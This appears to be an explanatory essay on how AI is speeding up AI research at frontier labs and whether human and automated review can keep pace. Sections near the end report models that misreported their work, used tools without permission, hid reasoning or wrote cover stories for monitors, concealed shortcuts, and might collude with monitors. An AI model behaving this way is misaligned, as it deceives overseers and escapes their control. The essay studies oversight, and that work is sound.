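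*Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) simulates teams of people and agents that choose between ways of working. Some teams keep all their past test results, which helps while conditions are stable. When the ranking of the options reverses, the old results delay the switch to the better one. Reviewers of a learning agent could make the same mistake if they let a long record of good behaviour outweigh a recent change.

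## How much AI is speeding up AI research

A company that uses AI to build better AI is an inner loop, like an agent that rewrites its own notes, but much larger. Its researchers and AI systems propose ideas, test them, keep what works and train the next model, which then helps to test the next ideas. Each round starts from the code, data and results of the last, so most of what they learn carries over. How much the company gets done between two human reviews depends partly on *AI R&D acceleration*, or how much faster AI capabilities improve because AI does part of the research.

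### An outside estimate from inside Anthropic

The fullest outside estimate is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computation used to train models, headcount and AI use.

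*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the METR team, and not all of its members agreed with the conclusion.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

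That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The estimate was 1.4 with models from all developers included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

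The result also depends on unreleased models. Without them, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with a new family of Claude models called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule this out. But a forum commenter, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. If that fit is right, progress has lastingly sped up by a factor closer to 1.6 than to 1.9, because the jump happened only once.

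A different measure gives a similar figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven months earlier, which is about 1.75 times as fast.

METR is less certain about the causes. It confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described early signs of such contributions.

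Readers cannot check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. METR takes no payment for such work, but it did use free access to Anthropic's models, and one team member had declined a job offer from the company. The index gives outsiders some independent grounds for believing in an acceleration, but they have to trust METR's judgement that AI caused most of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

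### What Anthropic measured itself

Anthropic's June figures describe the work rather than the resulting models. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

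Simple arithmetic supports the warning. Suppose coding used to take a share s of an engineer's time, and the rest of the job, such as deciding what to build, takes as long as ever. If each finished project still needs the same amount of code, then even instant coding can raise output by a factor of at most

1/(1 − s).

If coding took half of engineers' time, speeding it up could at most double their output, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa. An eightfold rise in output would require coding to have taken at least seven-eighths of the job. Engineers probably now write more code for each useful result. Anthropic's staff build exploratory tools and fix old problems they would otherwise have left alone. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.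 Lines of code are therefore a poor measure of the pace of research, but more code means more to check, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same small research task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. A program that runs 52 times faster does not make the research around it 52 times faster. The task also suits AI unusually well, because the goal never changes and every attempt can be graded automatically with a timer and correctness checks.

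METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a randomized trial of how a stronger model changes the speed of people's work. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had an AI model, this is the gain from a newer model, not the whole gain from using AI. The trial was a pilot with a single, well-defined task.

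Open-ended research is harder to score. In April 2026 Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers scored about 23 percent in about a week. The agents scored 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another.

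If the two researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents worked ten times as many hours and closed about four times as much of the gap. They were not obviously faster per hour, though the last part of a gap is often harder to close than the first. But agents can work in parallel and around the clock. Ten of them would complete 800 hours of work in less than three and a half days, so a supervisor who checked once a week would find the project already finished. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

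Anthropic also has some early evidence about research judgement. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher took an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 percent. Anthropic points out that it picked moments when the researchers chose badly, so these results do not show that the models' judgement matches that of researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, provided the judge did not just prefer the style of newer Claude models.

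### What staff report about their own speed

Staff surveys record how much faster people feel they work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In October, employees voting with emoji in informal polls on the company Slack reported an average gain of about 12 times from the best internal model. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

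People tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. In an experiment in early 2025, METR compared developers' estimates with measured times and found that they overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by 40 percentage points on average. METR's later survey of 349 technical workers, from February to April 2026, suggests that AI also increases speed more than it increases the value of the work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median reported value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the question's wording. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

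Seven respondents reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, gave the lowest answers of any group. They may have been better calibrated or may have overcorrected. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random.

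METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Larger polls fix only the sample size. October's figure of 12 may reflect a real increase since March, but it may also be due to a different question, more enthusiastic respondents or tasks that people took on because AI made them easy.

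### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains in three steps why researchers would need to work much more than twice as fast for capabilities to advance twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Her first step separates better algorithms from bigger training runs. *Effective compute*, a measure of overall capability, is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A better algorithm that needs half the computation for the same result counts as a doubling. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add:

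total growth = growth in algorithms + growth in training compute.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra growth. Let r be the old growth rate of training compute divided by that of algorithms. To speed up total growth by a factor a, algorithmic progress must speed up by

a + (a − 1)r.

For a doubling, this is 2.5 if r is 0.5 and 3 if r is 1, which matches Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

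Next, she considers what researchers need in order to find better algorithms. They need labour to think of ideas and write code, and compute to run the experiments. In a simple model in which both matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra therefore estimates a labour gain of about 4 to 9 times.

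Her last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that advances faster also uses up the easy ideas faster, so it needs an ever larger labour gain to hold the new pace. She estimates that after several months of this, the labour gain is perhaps tenfold, though she calls the figure very uncertain. She notes that it is close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported, but people overestimate their own gains, so the agreement only weakly supports her figure.

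Cotra compares ten times the labour to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is different from replacing each researcher with ten, because a team of ten spends much of its time coordinating.

Her method magnifies any error in METR's estimate. The table shows the first two steps applied to METR's different results, with r between one half and 1, assuming that extra labour caused all of the acceleration.

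| METR's estimate | Capability speed-up | Algorithm speed-up needed | Labour gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest analysis | 1.1 | 1.15–1.2 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 2.35–2.8 | 5.5–7.8 |
| Highest analysis | 2.9 | 3.85–4.8 | 15–23 |

The range of values widens from less than threefold in the first column of figures to more than tenfold in the last. A labour gain of ten is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, but the public data would also fit a gain of two or three.

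### Who paid for the experiments?

Cotra's second step assumes that experiment compute did not grow unusually fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it probably did grow unusually fast. If researchers can suddenly test many more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company can keep that growth steady and still expand its experiments.

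Tadepalli borrows a model from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Suppose AI makes labour K times as productive and the company also supplies K times the research compute. Progress then speeds up by K, since the exponents add up to 1, and labour gets 55 percent of the credit. Splitting the 80 percent that METR attributes to AI in the same proportion leaves AI with 44 percent and gives research compute 36 percent. METR had already assigned the other 20 percent to other causes. AI's share falls below half but remains the largest of the three.

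These shares depend on the price of extra compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli assumes each additional unit of compute costs the same and admits this is probably false. A company that needs more chips for experiments has to buy scarce hardware or take chips from training and customers. The more steeply the cost rises, the less compute the company will add and the more credit AI deserves. Tadepalli calculates that AI would get credit for the full 80 percent only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute.

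Published spending figures do not settle whether Tadepalli's argument is right. His argument requires research compute to have grown faster than before, either because total compute grew faster or because research got a larger share. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. That could fund many more experiments, but spending that grows by the same factor every year does not by itself explain why progress sped up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. Figures going back to 2024 that separated experiments from training and customer use would test Tadepalli's argument directly.

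If he is right, the labour gain is also much smaller than Cotra thinks. In Greenblatt's model, making algorithmic progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast takes 5.3 to 7.4 times the labour if compute stays on its previous trend, but only 2.5 to 3 times the labour if research compute rises in step with labour. The capability gain that METR measured is the same in both cases.

### Faster progress and self-sustaining acceleration

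A company can speed up once and stay at the new speed, or each gain can make the next one come sooner. If acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", according to the subtitle of Cotra's article. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now considers it much more likely than before that AI will soon be able to do all AI research. He has changed his mind only moderately about whether progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence, even with a fixed amount of compute.

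Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three stages. Better models have to add research labour, the labour has to increase total research effort, and the effort has to produce better models. He thinks the evidence for the first stage is strong, since a moderate rise in capability recently brought a large rise in labour. The evidence that effort produces better models has improved only a little.

He doubts the middle link most. If experiments are the limiting factor, adding labour eventually achieves little. Davidson infers from METR's result that compute has not been a strict bottleneck so far, because progress doubled when labour accelerated but compute growth did not. Tadepalli disputes the premise about compute growth. If Anthropic did expand its research compute faster than before, the doubling is much weaker evidence of what labour can achieve alone. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding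 Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli can accept this finding, since Anthropic could keep adding compute.

The strength of the whole loop determines whether successive improvements add up to a limited total or grow without limit. If each improvement leads to another that is 80 percent as large, the total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …, or five times the first improvement. If each is 120 percent as large as the one before, the total has no limit. Doubled progress over one year is consistent with either case. Davidson expects that full automation would make progress two to three times faster even without such runaway growth, and he does not think people could handle that.

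People who review research at fixed intervals can plan for a constant speedup more easily than for a growing one. If research stays at twice its old pace, each monthly review covers two months of progress at the old pace. If the pace also rises by 10 percent a month, it roughly triples in a year (1.1^12 ≈ 3.1), and each review then covers more than six months of such progress. A review schedule that worked at the start of the year would be far too slow by the end.

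### The speed ratio for research

With a tenfold labour gain, a monthly review covers about as much work as researchers used to do in ten months, but about two months of capability progress at the earlier pace. Reviewers who check the code and experiments therefore have ten months' worth of material in which something may have gone wrong, while those who test the finished model for new abilities have two months' worth of change to assess. If Tadepalli is right about compute, the ten months' worth of material shrinks to about three.

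In the earlier example with monthly reviews that catch half of all faults, a fault lasts 52 days on average. With ten times the labour, a company would do as much work in those 52 days as it used to in 520 days, or about 17 months. A flaw in a shared testing tool could then affect ten times as many experiments before anyone corrected it.

Cotra's factor of ten and Pope's figure of 1.26 billion brain updates per generation measure different things. Pope counts inner steps per outer correction, so his figure would double if generations were twice as long. Cotra compares the inner loop's speed with its own past speed, so her factor doesn't depend on how often reviews take place. To get a ratio like Pope's, one has to multiply her factor by the amount of work that used to fit between two reviews.

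To express research in Pope's terms, we have to choose what counts as a step. A company whose 1,000 researchers each ran one experiment a day would run 30,000 a month. With ten times the labour, and enough compute, it could run 300,000 between monthly reviews, about 1/4,200 of Pope's figure for brain updates. But if each experiment trains a small model with 10,000 weight adjustments, the total is three billion adjustments, more than twice his figure. The research is the same either way, so comparing the number of steps with a billion is very little help in judging whether reviewers can keep up.

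Perreault's measurements of artefacts and animal bodies avoid the problem of choosing a step because they compare how fast culture and biology change. The equivalent for AI would compare changes in what the systems can do with changes in what their reviewers can reliably check. METR's 1.9 does not provide that comparison because it does not measure whether reviewers have improved.

Evolution also has no equivalent of the researchers who work inside the loop. At Anthropic, people still choose the problems and judge the results, so they can correct a bad direction long before a formal review. They will make fewer of these everyday corrections as agents take over more of this work. In the 800-hour project, people set the direction at the start and the agents designed every experiment after that. A company that ran all its research this way would get more done in a given time and also go longer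 between human corrections. Cotra's factor of ten covers only the faster pace of work.

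## How long human review takes and what it catches

Researchers who get ten times as much done also produce about ten times as much work to check. By June 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and the company reported that human code review had become a new bottleneck. Its staff were also coming up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than they could pursue.

### Code review and Amdahl's law

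Anthropic explains the bottleneck with Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If review takes a share s of a work cycle and everything else becomes k times as fast, the whole cycle becomes

1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast. Suppose a change to the code used to take ten days, one of them for review. AI then makes the rest of the work ten times faster, so nine days shrink to 0.9. Review still takes a day, which brings the total to 1.9 days. The whole cycle is only 5.3 times faster, and review now takes up 53 percent of it instead of 10. If the rest of the work became a hundred times faster, a change would take 1.09 days, and 92 percent of that would be review. However fast the coding gets, the whole cycle can't become more than ten times faster while review takes a day.

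Amdahl's law leaves out the time a change spends waiting for a free reviewer. Suppose a team can review ten changes a day on average, and that changes arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review. In the standard queueing model, a change takes 1/(10 − a) days on average to get through, where a is the number that arrive each day. With five arrivals a day, that is about five hours. With nine it is a full day, and with 9.9 it is ten days. If more than ten arrive each day, the queue keeps growing. A team can therefore keep up as output rises, then fall far behind after a small further increase.

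A company in this position can let changes wait, have people spend less time on each line, or hand some of the review to software. Waiting protects quality but gives up part of the speed that AI brought. The cut in time per line can be very large. If Anthropic's engineers used to spend five hours a week reading one another's code, the eightfold rise in merged lines means they would now need 40 to read it as carefully. If they still spend five, each line gets an eighth of the attention, and they will probably catch fewer faults. In the earlier example of monthly reviews, halving the chance of catching a fault more than doubled the time it lasted. Anthropic has handed part of the review to software, which now reads every proposed change before it can merge.

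Hurried reading would do less harm if the code contained fewer faults. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026, and Anthropic's staff now correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier. But another Claude model judged whether the tasks succeeded, and staff may be making fewer corrections because they check less closely. Engineers may also have had more failures to find than before, even though the failure rate fell from 74 to 24 percent, if the number of such tasks more than tripled in those six months.

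A review cycle also includes fixing the faults it finds. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in cyber defence had moved from finding flaws to patching them fast enough.

### Outside reviews of whole models

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 14 edition is 186 pages long and covers models up to July 15. Anthropic had to judge whether AI had sped up its research enough to cross an early-warning threshold in its safety policy. As Cotra describes the policy, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much.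 Automation of the research must also be a plausible cause, rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. On November 5, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

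So METR and Anthropic hardly disagreed about the number. METR mainly corrected the impression that the public wording gave. It could not have settled whether the models were above or below the threshold of 2, because the estimate was so close to 2 and so uncertain.

From July 15 to November 5 is 113 days. METR got access on August 12, 28 days in, and kept it for 78 days. The review appeared a week later. If progress ran at about twice its earlier pace throughout, as METR estimates for October, Anthropic's models advanced as much in those 113 days as they used to in 226. At 1.3 or three times the earlier pace, which METR also considered possible, the figure would be 147 or 339 days. METR was preparing its larger assessment of the acceleration during the same weeks, so the review alone might have taken less time. The public waited all 113 days for an outside verdict, but Anthropic knew its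 own figures throughout and could have acted much sooner.

The first month of the delay passed before Anthropic published its report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now "seems like quite a while". He also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, had the authority to request an external review of the report but had not done so.

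Models that come into use after July 15 have to wait for the next report, unless Anthropic publishes something sooner. If each report covers six months and the outside verdict again comes 113 days after that period ends, a model that comes into use at a random time waits about 204 days on average. With a report every three months, it waits about 159. Doubling the number of reports would shorten the average wait by less than a quarter, because most of the wait comes after the reporting period ends.

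METR's earlier reviews took between one and about three months. On March 12, METR (2026) published its review of a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after receiving a version dated February 11. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

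| What METR reviewed | Date of the report | Date of the review | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | February 11 (version reviewed) | March 12 | 29 |
| Automated research, February report | February | May 8 | 69 to 96 |
| Misalignment, August report | August 14 | October 20 | 67 |
| Automated research, August report | August 14 | November 5 | 83 |

The review of automated research took about as long in autumn as in spring, although Anthropic's models were probably improving faster by autumn. The lightweight review took only 16 days less than the one for which METR had extensive internal data. If that is typical, much of the delay has little to do with how thorough the review is.

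In spring, the delay helped METR reach its conclusion. METR judged that Anthropic's February evidence did not support the claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one and had overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. METR would probably have rejected the claim on the report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development by itself in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields. Waiting for such evidence makes the verdict more reliable, but the verdict would come too late if a model turned out to be dangerous.

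The spring review may also have influenced the next round. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated research before the August report. The policy that took effect in July covers acceleration short of full automation, a possibility METR had found missing. If METR's criticism prompted the change, Anthropic took about two months to act on it.

Published evaluation periods at other developers are rare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives one, from February 16 to March 16, for a pilot assessment of AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Those four weeks are the period METR assessed, so they don't include all the time until publication. Release dates are a poor substitute because developers can start testing long before they announce a model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new model on September 30, and Google opened it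 to everyone on October 13, but those 13 days don't measure how long Google spent on review.

An outside reviewer would have little time between model releases. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, released two more models later that month and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. If a company releases a leading model every month, a review that takes 113 days will appear when the model is three or four versions old.

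Anthropic has since tried to bring reviewers in earlier. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of employees. It wants outside evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Reviewers who already have this access could start before a report exists, which might save most of the first month. For the November review, however, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

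### Stopping a release and finding a fault late

OpenAI's own testers worked quickly enough for the company to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026, days or weeks before the planned launch. The model could finish more difficult tasks without help than its predecessors. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. She said it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

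This was blocking review, and it protected users from both faults. Comparing a model with its predecessor is also fairly fast, since testers can run the same tests on both. It reveals a decline but can miss a fault that the two models share. Tests can also lose their usefulness. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that its models scored too close to the maximum for further gains to show.

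The inner loop continued after OpenAI cancelled the release. The company turned to improving the safety of future models, which it expects to be even more capable. If nobody found what made GPT-6.1 Astra less honest, the same problem could recur in one of those models, and testers would have to catch it again.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discloses that in one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them, which a reviewer relying on the reasoning would have missed, rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. An engineer who counted only the discussed shortcuts would have seen a large improvement.

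The review came after training had already changed the model's behaviour. Reading the reasoning more often would not have helped catch shortcuts that were missing from it. To find those, someone had to compare the reasoning with what the model did. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Some faults last far longer than any review of a report takes. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the automated filters meant to block dangerous requests, had a gap that it failed to notice for eleven months. If someone had checked the filters every month with an even chance of noticing the gap each time, the probability of missing it in all ten checks would have been 0.5¹⁰, or less than one in a thousand. More likely, nobody was checking often enough, or the checks could not detect this kind of gap.

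### Models in use before release

A review that decides whether to release a model comes too late to catch what the model does inside the company before then. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Mills also reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

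The sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say what share of employees agrees with them, but both companies' replies are consistent with a real problem. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins in training, and that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to allow more security work.

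Some employees and researchers propose keeping future leading models for internal use only. This would protect the public from direct misuse, but the models could still help build their successors. Outsiders can start testing a model for themselves when it is released, so an internal model might also get less outside scrutiny. For work inside the company, it matters whether a check comes before internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review process before internal deployment. Its section on internal use separates blocking measures, such as code review and sandboxes, from monitoring afterwards.

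The same review can therefore block one group's use of a model but come after another group has started using it. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra came before any customer could use the model. If engineers were already using it in their own work, the tests came too late to protect that work.

| Case | Kind of review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes at Anthropic | Blocking | Human review became a bottleneck |
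| Pre-training of a recent Anthropic model | Blocking | The start of training waited for security work |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Blocking for release | OpenAI cancelled the release |
| Anthropic's models of July 15 | After the fact | METR's verdict appeared 113 days later |
| Gap in Anthropic's classifiers | After the fact | The gap lasted eleven months |
| Google's penalty on written reasoning | After the fact | The model had already learned to mention fewer shortcuts |
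| Unreleased models in internal use | After the fact, if the only review is the one before release | Sources report trouble controlling them in tests |

### Estimating what reviewers miss

These cases show that a review can stop a finished model and that a serious fault can last for most of a year. They don't show how often reviews catch faults, because that requires knowing the total number of faults, including those nobody has found. Companies also largely decide for themselves which cases to disclose, and faults that reviewers fixed quickly and quietly are unlikely to make the news. Zeff calls the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case, which could mean that few models warrant cancellation or that few reviews are strict enough.

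Two separate reviews of the same model would allow a better estimate of how many faults are missed, by a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the company's reviewers find 20 faults and outside reviewers find 15, with 10 on both lists. The outside reviewers have found half of the faults on the company's list. If they found half of all faults, there are 30 in total, and 5 are on neither list.

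The method works only if the reviewers search independently. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's own account, so they had little chance of finding a fault that Anthropic had missed. Reviewers with employee-level access could make their own list of faults before seeing the company's. Even then, the estimate would be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to detect. For example, if both teams relied on a model's written reasoning, both would miss any shortcuts the reasoning left out.

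## Whether automated checks and deliberate pauses can keep pace

A developer whose reviewers have fallen behind can speed up the checking, mostly by giving it to AI, or slow down the learning by holding back training or use until people have caught up. Developers can expand checking faster with AI because starting a thousand copies of a model is easier than hiring a thousand engineers. In 2026 leading developers used both approaches to some extent.

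### Checks at machine speed

Anthropic has published one test of the AI reviewer that reads every proposed change to its code. Using old changes, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat site, before they reached users. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the figure measures what the reviewer adds to human checking, not how well it would do alone. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless changes the reviewer would also have flagged.

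Catching a third of the bugs that people miss is not enough to offset the growth in code. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, so suppose each line is as likely as before to contain such a bug. Eight times as many lines then contain eight times as many of these bugs. After the reviewer catches a third, 5.3 times the old number remain. It would have to catch seven-eighths to keep incidents at their old level.

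Automation mainly allows checks to happen more often and cover more. OpenAI, for example, now requires automated monitoring of every reinforcement learning run in which its stronger models use tools, according to an August statement that Mowshowitz quotes.

The response can also be fast. In the same statement, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its software detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. The whole cycle could take about an hour, compared with the 113 days before METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models. But METR had to judge how much risk a whole set of models posed,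 which is much harder than spotting an unauthorized action.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use. A company whose models do ten times as much work therefore needs ten times as much computing power for monitoring, which it can buy. It needs ten times as many reviewers only if the number of alerts that people must read also grows tenfold. Automated checks could also continue after the work no longer depends on people, which is when Byrnes fears supervision will lapse.

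Automation helps less with new kinds of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long-running tasks and used by some of the company's staff, that failed in ways the existing tests did not cover. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Running the old tests every hour would not have revealed these failures. In the earlier formula for how long a fault lasts, automation can make the interval T very short, but the chance of catching a fault, p, stays near zero for a kind of fault nobody has thought to look for.

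### When the reviewer has the same blind spot

An AI reviewer may also share the faults of the AI it reviews. If Claude misunderstands how a piece of software handles errors, a second copy of Claude will probably misunderstand it too and approve the code.

Adding more copies of a model doesn't remove its blind spots. Suppose a model can't detect a fifth of all faults and catches nine-tenths of the rest. One copy misses 28 percent of faults. Three copies that search separately miss just over 20 percent, and a thousand copies still miss 20 percent. Two different models that each miss 28 percent would together miss only about 8 percent if their blind spots were unrelated. But models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so their blind spots probably overlap.

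An AI reviewer could also mislead people deliberately. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, considers a stage when AI may do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be good at deception. It recommends that developers then consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, lists collusion between models and their monitors among the more exotic ways monitoring could fail, along with ordinary ones such as software outages and people ignoring alerts because so many are false. He considers monitoring highly effective with today's models, but no substitute for aligning them.

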